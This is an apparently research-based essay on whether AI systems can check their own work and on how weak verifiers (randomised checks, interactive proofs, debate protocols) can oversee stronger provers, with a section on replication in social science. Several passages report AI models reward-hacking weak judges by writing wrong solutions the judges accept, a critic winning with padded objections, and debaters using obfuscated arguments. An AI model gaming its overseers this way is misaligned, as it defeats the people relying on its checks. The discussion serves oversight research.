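A pass is weak evidence that a solution is correct because most first attempts were wrong. The averages are consistent with each other if about 31 of every 100 first attempts were correct. The agents' checks would then pass 28 of those 31, along with 27 of the 69 wrong ones. A pass would therefore raise the probability that a solution is correct from 31% to about 51%, which is not enough to rely on. The agents repaired only half of the errors they detected, but their final solutions were still correct 25 percentage points more often than their first ones.

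In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 requests for changes to the same software. The agent itself decided when each change was finished, got no feedback on whether it worked, and started the next request in a fresh conversation. Averaged across the models, the software passed all the hidden tests at the end of 51% of the chains. Opus 5.5 did best, with 67%. A request that started from faulty code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code.

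Five models also reviewed finished code without knowing who had written it. Their judgments of whether it worked were correct 53% of the time, little better than chance. In another experiment, agents were told after each failed request only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the code. This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, so the agents could fix some mistakes that they had not been able to find on their own.

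### The gap between producing and judging

Checking one's own answers is useful only if one judges them better than one produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure this in *Mind the Gap*. They have a model answer each question many times, give more weight to the answers it rates highly, and calculate how much accuracy improves. This improvement is the *generation-verification gap*. In the simplest version, the model approves or rejects each answer and they keep only the approved ones.

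Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 60 times. It approves 54 of the 60 right answers and 28 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 82 approved answers, 54 are right, or about 66%, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered accuracy is about 6 percentage points. If the model had approved 36 of the wrong answers, 54 of the 90 approved answers would be right, which is still 60%, so filtering would not have improved accuracy. Filtering helps exactly when the model approves right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

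The accuracy of the model's verdicts can be misleading. A model that gets 95% of its answers right and approves all of them gives the correct verdict 95% of the time, but its gap is zero. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a similar measure called verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the approved answers minus the accuracy of all answers.

The size of the gap depends on the task. Song and colleagues found gaps of less than one percentage point on trivia questions, even for a model with 72 billion parameters. Recognising the right answer to a trivia question takes the same knowledge as producing it. Sudoku is different, because anyone can check a completed grid by looking for repeated numbers. On small 4-by-4 puzzles, the same model was right about 9% of the time, and filtering raised this to 26%. But three smaller models gained practically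 nothing, because they couldn't carry out the check even though their instructions explained how.

Song and colleagues also trained models on the answers the models had approved, then repeated the process with the improved models. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed in small and large models. The answers also became less varied. Given many attempts at each question, the trained models were less likely to get it right at least once, perhaps because they had rejected rare correct answers. This gives some support to the premise Augmentation, since a model that learns only from its own verdicts soon stops gaining from them. The finding doesn't apply to a model that gets new information from elsewhere.

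### Missing one's own mistakes

Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes became less accurate when they tried. On one set of school-level word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after it reviewed its answers once, and to 89% after a second review.

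A model might fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the necessary knowledge, or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations with two tests. In one, an error is placed in the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. In the other, the same error is placed in the user's message, and the model responds. If the model corrects the error only in the user's message, it had the knowledge to correct it in its own reply.

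He measures the blind spot as 1 minus the ratio of the model's success rate on its own errors to its success rate on the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% for 14 models without special training in reasoning. In one example, a model failed to correct its own statement that 1 + 1 is 3, but corrected the user for saying the same thing.

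The cause seems to be training. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "hold on" in collections of training examples. At least half of the examples in ordinary collections contained none. The typical example contained 30 such words in one collection written by reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and 170 in another. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did better on their own errors than on the user's. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the other models' blind spot by 89%, and training one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

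However, Tsui had planted these errors. When he took mistakes that models had made on their own and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, so the 64.5% figure doesn't measure how often models overlook mistakes in ordinary use.

Reasoning models have therefore overcome part of the problem Huang and colleagues described, but they still need outside feedback. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a critique from a second model doesn't count as external evidence merely because somebody requested it separately. Unless the second model has made a new observation, it is drawing another inference from much the same record. Running a program or a proof checker provides a new observation.

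*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such an observation helps by asking models to prove theorems in Lean, the proof checker. On 230 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 6 times when it had to answer all at once without tools, and 163 times when it could run Lean, read the error messages and try again. Lean's feedback accounted for most of this improvement, though having more attempts might also have helped. On a smaller set of 72 problems, the model solved 43 or 44 with all its tools and only 4 when it could keep working but couldn't run Lean.

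### Training a verifier for the verifier

A proof written in ordinary language usually can't be checked by running a program or looking up a final answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check such proofs, including its own.

1. Human experts gave AI-written proofs a score of 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors, and 0 if they had fatal ones.
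2. The researchers trained a verifier to describe the faults in a proof and give it a score. They rewarded scores close to the experts'.
3. The verifier could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults. Experts therefore scored the verifier's reports as well, and the researchers trained a second verifier, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the reported faults were real. Its judgements became part of the first verifier's reward.
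4. The researchers trained a proof-writing model to assess each of its own proofs. The improved verifier, which could by then do both jobs, scored the proof and the assessment.

Before the last step, the proof-writing model tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. The new reward discouraged this by giving a weight of 0.76 to the proof and 0.24 to the model's assessment of it. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earned 1. A worthless proof earned 0.24 if the model accurately explained why it was worthless, and nothing if the model rated it as perfect.

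For the hardest problems, the final model started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and used the faults it found to write better proofs. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and for the unsolved problems the model usually found real faults in its own proofs.

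The meta-verifier's job is easier than the verifier's, because deciding whether a reported fault is real takes less skill than finding it. A second level of checking can therefore help without being more capable than the first, and adding it need not start an endless regress. Both levels still depend on the experts who scored the initial examples. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the experts' labels, and the researchers say that the two agreed well.

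One reported improvement is weaker evidence than the competition results. The average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier assigned those scores, and the researchers had trained the verifier to get high scores from it. Some of the increase may reflect the meta-verifier's errors.

Repeating a check 64 times is also less reassuring if every repetition has the same bias. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a solution that a model graded 7 out of 7 in all 16 attempts, although the human grade was 5. In one attempt, the model flagged a mistake but dismissed it as a typographical error. Averaging the 16 grades or taking a vote would still have given 7. A procedure that made the model argue for rival grades produced a 5, though it also had a tie-breaking rule that favoured strictness.

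### Whether better models judge themselves better

More capable models produce better answers, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to find. Song and colleagues measured how much models improved their answers by checking them. They divided this gain by the room for improvement, because a model that is already 99% accurate can gain only one percentage point. With some methods of checking, the relative gain rose steadily with the computing power used to train the model, and the smallest models hardly improved at all. But the study covered models up to 2024 that had learned only to continue text, without later training in following instructions or reasoning.

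Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Larger models judged answers more accurately overall. But models gained least from checking their own answers, and the better solvers gained no more than the others. Models were also more likely to approve a wrong answer if it was their own or came from a closely related model. In the Qwen3 family, training in reasoning raised answer accuracy by an average of 35% but reduced the benefit of a separate self-check.

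This may be partly because reasoning models check themselves while they work, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, but in 1% to 2% of those from two older families. A small gain from a second check shows that asking the model to check again is of little use, but it doesn't prove that the model is bad at checking itself.

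The mistakes that stronger models still make are also harder to find and correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three older models. The most accurate, from DeepSeek, answered 94% of questions correctly but corrected only about 17% of its errors, while the other two corrected 27% and 29%. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own and one another's mathematics. All three most easily caught the errors of Sonnet 4, the weakest model. Sonnet 4 couldn't reliably find errors in the stronger models' work, and Gemini was worse at finding its own errors than those of either other model.

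Larger models therefore become better checkers, but they don't reliably catch a larger share of their own mistakes, because those mistakes also become harder to catch. This is the part of the equal-limits claim that fits language models best. Models can still end up with very different amounts of error. A model that makes 6 mistakes in 100 answers and corrects one is left with 5, while a model that makes 40 and corrects 10 is left with 30.

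Training can make a language model better at checking its answers without making the model larger. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so. They also became better at judging another model's solutions, which suggests they had learned a general skill rather than something about themselves.

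### Different models with the same mistakes

If models accept too many of their own wrong answers, the obvious remedy is to have a different model check them. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most when the model checking an answer came from a different model family from the one that wrote it. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. The researchers compare this with self-enhancement bias, people's tendency to judge themselves more favourably than the evidence warrants.

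*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models favoured their own errors when checking answers to questions about medical images. The study used six models and 122,364 judgements. A lenient checker might approve too many wrong answers from every model, so the study allowed for each checker's leniency and for how convincing each model's wrong answers were. The checkers didn't know which model had written an answer, so the reason may be a shared blind spot or a familiar style.

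Models from different companies also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several hundred models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common. In the most extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated connection.

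*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one question, all 37 chose the same one of nine wrong options, and on six others 36 of them did. Some of this agreement arose because the test was flawed, so the rates of shared error are somewhat too high, but the errors that remain are often confident. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got 6 of 46 difficult science questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both usually gave it consistently. The sample is too small to establish how common this is, but it gives a reason not to treat agreement between two companies' models as proof that an answer is right.

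### Reports about internal states

Researchers can also ask a model what is going on inside it and test its reports by changing its internal state. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic first published in 2025, describes experiments that use these activations.

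1. Find the pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, by comparing the model's activations on text with and without it.
2. Tell the model that somebody may inject a "thought" into its activations.
3. Add the pattern in some trials and leave the activations alone in others.
4. Ask whether the model notices an injected thought, and what the thought is about.

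The trials without an injection are essential, because a model that always said yes would be credited with detecting every injection even if it knew nothing about itself. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), told the model that half of the trials had no injection, and scored detecting a thought separately from naming it.

In the original experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the right concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and other models did worse. In the example with capital letters, it reported an injected thought before it had written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own earlier words. But it also described the thought as "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishments prompted by the question, so a report that correctly identifies the injection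 can still be wrong about other details.

In another experiment, closer to checking an answer, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. When he also added the pattern for that word to the model's earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended on those activations as well as the text, and changing them could make the answer wrong.

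## A weak checker that questions stronger provers

For many precisely stated questions, a verifier can be much less capable than the system it checks. Gumbau Mezquita's tower of AI supervisors depends on a version of the opposite premise, that a verifier must be about as capable as whatever it verifies. Language models often miss the mistakes of stronger models, which makes this premise plausible, but the simplest counterexample uses only school arithmetic and a coin.

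### Checking a product without working it out

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The usual way to multiply two matrices A and B, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, takes *n*³ multiplications of numbers, because each of the *n*² entries in the result takes *n* multiplications. Faster methods exist, but the best known still take considerably more than *n*² steps.

Suppose someone else has done the multiplication and claims that the product is C. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check the claim.

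1. Make a column *r* of *n* numbers by flipping a coin for each one and writing 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by *r*, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(B*r*).
3. Multiply C by *r*.
4. If A(B*r*) and C*r* differ, reject C. If they agree, repeat with new coin flips, and accept C after *k* rounds without a difference.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). Suppose C has 13 in place of 12. Two of the four possible columns *r* reveal the mistake.

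| *r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | agree |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | agree |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | differ |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | differ |

At least half of the possible choices of *r* reveal any given mistake, however large the matrices are. Suppose C has a wrong entry in column *j*. With every other coin flip fixed, changing the *j*th number in *r* from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results, in the row with the wrong entry, by the size of the error. The gap therefore can't be zero for both values, so at least one of them reveals the mistake.

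A wrong product passes all *k* rounds with probability at most 1/2ᵏ, which for 20 rounds is less than one in a million. Each round takes about 3*n*² multiplications. For matrices with 10,000 rows, 20 rounds take 6 billion multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes a trillion.

This is bounded verification with a known probability of error. The bound is the same whether C came from a careless student or a superintelligence, as long as whoever supplied C could not predict the coin flips.

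### A program that helps to check itself

Freivalds's method needs only the answer from the other party. For many problems the answer alone is not enough, but a verifier can ask more questions. In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed *program checkers*, which test a program's answer by running the same program on other inputs. If the program is right on every input, the checker must accept the answer. If the answer is wrong, the checker must reject it with high probability. If the answer is right but the program makes mistakes on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject it.

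Their best-known example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. Nobody knows a fast way to check this for all graphs. Suppose a program outputs that two graphs, G and H, are not isomorphic.

1. The checker flips a coin to choose G or H, and keeps the result secret.
2. It shuffles the names of the points in the chosen graph.
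3. It asks the program whether G is isomorphic to the shuffled graph.

If the program was right about G and H, the correct answer is "yes" when the coin chose G and "no" when it chose H. But if G and H are isomorphic, shuffled copies of them look alike. The program's answer then can't depend on the coin, so it disagrees with the coin half of the time, and 20 rounds will almost certainly expose the mistake. When the program says that two graphs *are* isomorphic, the checker asks further questions to find, point by point, a renaming that turns one graph into the other, and then checks that renaming without the program's help.

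As with Roxanne's fuel gauge, all the evidence comes from the thing being tested, but a program that is wrong about G and H fails this test. Self-verification can therefore produce real evidence, as long as a small independent part, here the checker and its coin, chooses the questions.

### Convincing a verifier that cannot solve the problem

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier questions a prover. The verifier can flip coins and must finish in polynomial time, so its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. The prover has unlimited computing power but may be dishonest. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover may have more than a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

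A counting problem shows what such a verifier can do. Suppose a logical formula has 100 variables, each true or false, and we want to know how many of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations make it true. No computer could try them all. But the verifier can turn the formula into a polynomial *g* that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*. The count is the sum of *g* over all the combinations. The verifier can't compute this sum, but it can compute *g* at any single point, including points where the variables are neither 0 nor 1.

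Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to use this, called the sum-check protocol. It works the same way on the formula "*x* or *y*", which is true for three of the four combinations of values for *x* and *y*. Suppose a dishonest prover claims it is true for all four.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over *y* as a polynomial in *x*. The true one is *x* + 1. The prover can't send that, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so it sends 2*x* + 1, whose values add up to 4.
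2. The verifier picks a random value for *x*, say 5. The prover's polynomial gives 11, so the prover now has to defend the claim that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 11. The true sum is 6.
3. The verifier asks for *g*(5, *y*) as a polynomial in *y*. The true one is 5 − 4*y*. The prover needs values that add up to 11, so it sends 5 + *y*.
4. The verifier picks a random value for *y*, say 3, and computes *g*(5, 3) itself. The result is −7, but the prover's polynomial gives 8, so the verifier rejects the claim.

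Each false answer forces the prover into another one, until the verifier reaches a question that it can answer alone. The prover escapes only if a random number lands where the true and false polynomials happen to agree, and two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. With 100 variables, a degree of at most 10 in each, and random numbers from a range of a trillion, the chance of escape is at most one in a billion. (The full protocol does its arithmetic modulo a large prime, which keeps the numbers small.)

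Adi Shamir extended the method in 1990 to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, turned out to be exactly PSPACE. One problem in PSPACE is deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an *N*-by-*N* board, if the rules limit the length of the game to a polynomial in *N*. If you lose to a strong player, you may just have played badly, but an interactive proof can convince you that no defence would have worked.

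The verifier's questions have to be random. If the prover could predict them, it could work out the whole conversation beforehand, and the verifier would learn no more than it could from a short written proof.

Gumbau Mezquita's claim that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast rests partly on the fact that checking a safety property of a system in one fixed, finite environment can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. But his proof applies only to verifiers that work alone, run in polynomial time and never make a mistake. Shamir's verifier gets help from a prover and accepts a tiny probability of error, so the proof doesn't apply to it. A one-in-a-billion chance of error is probably smaller than the chance that the verifier's hardware fails, though Gumbau Mezquita could still insist on infallibility. Shamir's theorem doesn't affect Gumbau Mezquita's other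 claim, about all finite environments at once, because verifying a system across all of them is undecidable.

Shamir's theorem guarantees only that a prover who answers the verifier's questions can hardly ever pass off a false claim as true. It doesn't ensure that such a prover exists. An honest prover may need exponential time to answer, and if nobody can solve the problem, nobody can give the proof. A capable prover that refuses to answer doesn't help either.

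### Provers who cannot talk to each other

A single prover can adapt each answer to the questions it has already heard. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed in 1990 that a verifier can learn much more from two provers who cannot communicate than from one. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, but neither knows what the verifier asks the other. The verifier asks one prover several related questions, repeats one of them to the other, and rejects the claim if the answers differ.

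To avoid contradicting each other, the provers must answer as if they were both reading from one fixed text. This text may be exponentially long, so the verifier could never read it all. But the provers must encode it with polynomials, which spread any error over most of the text, so a few random questions are enough to reveal it. Such a verifier can handle exactly the problems in NEXP, whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. This result, MIP = NEXP, depends on keeping the provers apart, because provers that can secretly talk are in effect a single prover, and the guarantee is lost.

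The provers might also share entangled quantum particles. Measuring these gives correlations that no prior agreement could produce, although the provers still can't use them to send messages. Entanglement may help provers cheat, but it also lets the verifier set tests that only entangled provers can pass. Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved in 2020 that MIP* = RE, where the star stands for entanglement and RE is a class that includes the halting problem. If a program eventually stops, two entangled provers can convince a verifier that it does, in a time that depends on the program's length and not on how long it runs.

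This doesn't contradict Turing, because the verifier doesn't decide alone whether a program stops. The provers must already know that it does, and there is no computable limit on how much entanglement they may need. No general method of this kind can convince the verifier that a program runs forever. The same limit applies to many safety properties, which require that a program *never* do something.

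### Debate and human judgement

All of these verifiers deal with mathematical questions. Whether a contract is well drafted, or an AI system's advice is honest, depends on human judgement, which nobody has a formula for. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, treat human judgement as a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. They point out that IP = PSPACE no longer holds when computations may consult such a box. The sum-check protocol illustrates the difficulty, because its verifier asked for a polynomial's value at *x* = 5, and a person's yes-or-no opinion of a contract has no value there.

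Competition between provers can partly replace the polynomials. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that a million-step computation gives a certain result, and the other, Bob, denies it. Alice states what the state of the computation was at its halfway point. Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this with that half. After about 20 rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks it. With perfect play, a judge who works in polynomial time can settle every problem in PSPACE this way. But perfect play may require the honest debater to do an exponential amount of work.

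The 2023 protocol removes that requirement. Alice writes out her whole computation, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more time than the computation takes and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The debaters can also question separate copies of each other, much as a verifier questions provers who cannot communicate. With language models, this only requires removing earlier messages from the copy's input.

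Another version allows for judges who disagree. If Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, she might leave one out and estimate that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters examine that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to her estimate. The number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the review, as long as small changes in the raters' opinions have only a limited effect on the review's conclusion. But with the constants in the paper, even a favourable case needs about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, though a sharper analysis could presumably reduce this. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's effort by how many bits of the debate the judge must read, and concludes that complex tasks should need very few human judgements.

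The 2023 protocol works only if Alice can write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. Debaters can avoid this requirement by zooming in on one part of an unwritten argument, but then they face the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly establish that the number is not prime, so Bob knows that one of her claims is false. But he can't tell which one without finding a factor, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time, so Alice wins with a bad argument.

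*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier job. He only estimates how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, and Alice has to say which estimate is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't find an estimate that is far wrong, so she gains almost nothing. The paper proves that an honest Bob can succeed on average with effort comparable to Alice's.

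*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol that works for each question, not just on average. Suppose a claim counts as true if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted as support. Bob can pick one of her supporting papers at random and have at least a 25% chance of exposing her, without knowing where the mistakes are. If each paper leads to a further debate of the same kind, his chance after five levels is still at least 1 in 1,024, so a few thousand debates would very probably catch her. By comparison, checking everything would mean examining more than nine billion claims if there were 99 papers at each level.

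If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she then loses even if she is right. Her argument about the prime number fails for the same reason, since a factor in any one range refutes it. A long mathematical proof is just as sensitive, because one bad step can ruin it. These debates therefore suit conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. A proof kernel is better for checking arguments in which every step matters. Li and colleagues also show that no protocol can do substantially better while it treats human judgement as a black box.

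### Experiments with weaker judges

These theorems assume that the debaters play well and the judge answers the last small question correctly. Experiments can show what happens with real models and people.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge didn't see the right answers and could solve only about 67% of the test problems. When the judge worked alone, the stronger model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near the peak. Training with the right answers gave 77.3%. A weak judge can therefore help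 train a model that does better than the judge, and a critic makes this safer.

The judge could still be fooled. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues also raised accuracy, but that its critics learned to win with spurious objections.

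*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when a critic helps, by pairing five stronger models with weaker judges on programming tasks and logic puzzles. In three pairs, the judge assessed solutions better after hearing a critic than after hearing only the solver's own defence. In the other two, the critic made no difference. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result makes sense, because a critic that names an input on which a program fails gives even a weak judge something to test. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

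Human judges have gained from debate too, but only modestly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology, then to read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a correct general belief about the technology and about half with a false one. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while hearing a single adviser argue for one answer didn't help. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

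No experiment has come close to the error rates of Freivalds's check. His verifier ends with a calculation it can do almost perfectly, and repeating the check with new coin flips reduces the error as far as one likes. A judge with a weakness for long arguments has the same weakness in every debate, so repetition doesn't remove it. The theorems about debate also assume that the honest side can recognise a bad step. Two copies of one model may overlook the same mistake, in which case neither points it out to the judge.

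### What remains in the trusted base

As with a proof checker, someone first has to specify the claim exactly. This is easy for a claim about a matrix product and hard for "this system will act in our interests".

A weak verifier also has to be sound itself. For Freivalds's check, the trusted base is a short program, the hardware that runs it and a source of random numbers that the prover can't predict. With two provers, it includes whatever stops them from communicating, and in a debate it includes the judge. The premise Regress applies to all of these, but none of them has to become more intelligent as the provers do.

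The trusted base also includes the theorems that justify these methods. The first version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the paper's current authors later found and corrected. The 2023 result about judges who disagree has a formal proof in Lean, with constants that differ from those in the paper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the Lean constants if unsure.

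## A civilisation that augments itself

Two provers that can talk to each other are in effect one prover. According to the premise Collectives, checkers work similarly, and even a whole civilisation counts as one more agent with an agent's limits. A group might still leave much less error than any member would alone. A civilisation can also try to make its members more intelligent, but this changes the people who do the checking.

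### Five reviewers and a shared blind spot

Suppose a dam's design contains a serious error, and five engineers review it. Each misses such errors 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all five miss the error is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. To do as well alone, one engineer would have to become 10,000 times less likely to miss such an error.

Now suppose that all five trained at the same school, and that 5% of serious errors are of a kind the school never taught anyone to look for. All five engineers miss these errors. They also each miss about 5.3% of other serious errors, independently of one another, so each engineer's overall miss rate is still 10%. The chance that all five miss a given serious error is now 5% plus less than one in a million, which is 5,000 times the earlier figure.

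With the blind spot, a second reviewer reduces the risk from 10% to 5.3%, and a third reduces it to 5.01%. No number of additional graduates of the same school could reduce it below 5%. Adding one engineer who trained elsewhere, and who misses 10% of errors regardless of which ones the others miss, would reduce it to 0.5%.

Improving every reviewer can make the panel worse. Suppose each engineer on a panel misses 10% of errors, but the panel as a whole misses only 5% because the engineers don't all miss the same ones. They then all take the same course, which cuts each engineer's rate to 6% but leaves them all missing the same errors, so the panel's rate rises to 6%.

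Real groups fall somewhere between full independence and complete agreement. Language models share many mistakes even when different companies built them, and none of the twelve referees of the Kepler proof could check all its calculations. To find out how many errors a community misses, somebody has to test its accepted results by a different method.

### What social scientists found when they checked their own work

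The largest test of this kind is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part and drew claims from 3,900 journal papers published between 2009 and 2018 in fields such as psychology, economics and criminology.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports the results of SCORE teams repeating 164 of these studies with new data. About 49% gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. Another 40% showed no significant effect, and about 10% gave a significant result with a different pattern. The typical replication had a more than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, so small samples don't explain the failures. The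 typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

A failed replication doesn't prove that the original study was wrong. The researchers picked only positive results, some of which would have been partly due to luck, so they expected the replications to find somewhat smaller effects. What counts as repeating a study can also be unclear. If the original asked Americans about President Obama in 2009, a replication could ask about Obama again or about the current president. Tyner and colleagues therefore applied thirteen criteria for success and got rates between 29% and 75%. The most generous criterion pools the new data with the old, so the original result counts partly as evidence for itself. Zimmer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that Tim Parker, a biologist outside the project, found the low rate in line with earlier, smaller studies.

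Adding reviewers would probably not have prevented many of these failures, because reviewers of the same paper lack the same information. They rarely learn of experiments that the authors tried and left out, and most published experiments are successes. Tyner and colleagues estimated that 90% of the claims in a subsample of 200 papers were statistically significant. Reviewers often can't examine the data either. Another SCORE team found data available for only 24% of 600 papers. A replication doesn't depend on this missing information, because it produces new observations.

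SCORE also measured how much independent checkers differ. For each of 100 papers, at least five analysts took the original data and chose their own way of answering the original question. If they had all made the same choices, the later analyses would have added nothing to the first. Only 34% of the analyses found nearly the same effect size as the paper, but 74% reached the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

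The check was slow. SCORE began in 2019 and published its main results in April 2026, 7 to 17 years after the papers in its sample appeared. It repeated only about 4% of them. Methods that take less work might have given some warning. When researchers asked people to predict which claims would replicate, the best measures of their forecasts were right 76% to 78% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. Three automated methods were not consistently effective.

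So scientists found a great deal of error in their own profession's work without outside help. But they used the original materials in the replications where they could. If a questionnaire doesn't measure what its designers think it measures, the original study and the replication will both be wrong in the same way, and their agreement will look like a successful replication.

### Whether a group can be its own final judge

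Nova Spivack, a technology entrepreneur, believes he has proved that no single institution can decide every claim without ever endorsing a false one or missing a true one. His paper, *No Institution Can Be the Final Judge*, considers courts, scientific bodies and AI regulators. He published it on his own website, where he reports that the proof assistant Lean has checked the proofs.

The main proof reduces to the halting problem. It assumes that the institution reaches its verdicts by a procedure a computer could carry out, and that the claims put to it can describe arbitrary computations, including its own. Courts seldom hear such claims. Any real court will also hear only finitely many cases, and Turing's theorem doesn't rule out a correct verdict on every case in a finite list. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from Spivack's definitions, but people have to judge whether a court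 fits those definitions.

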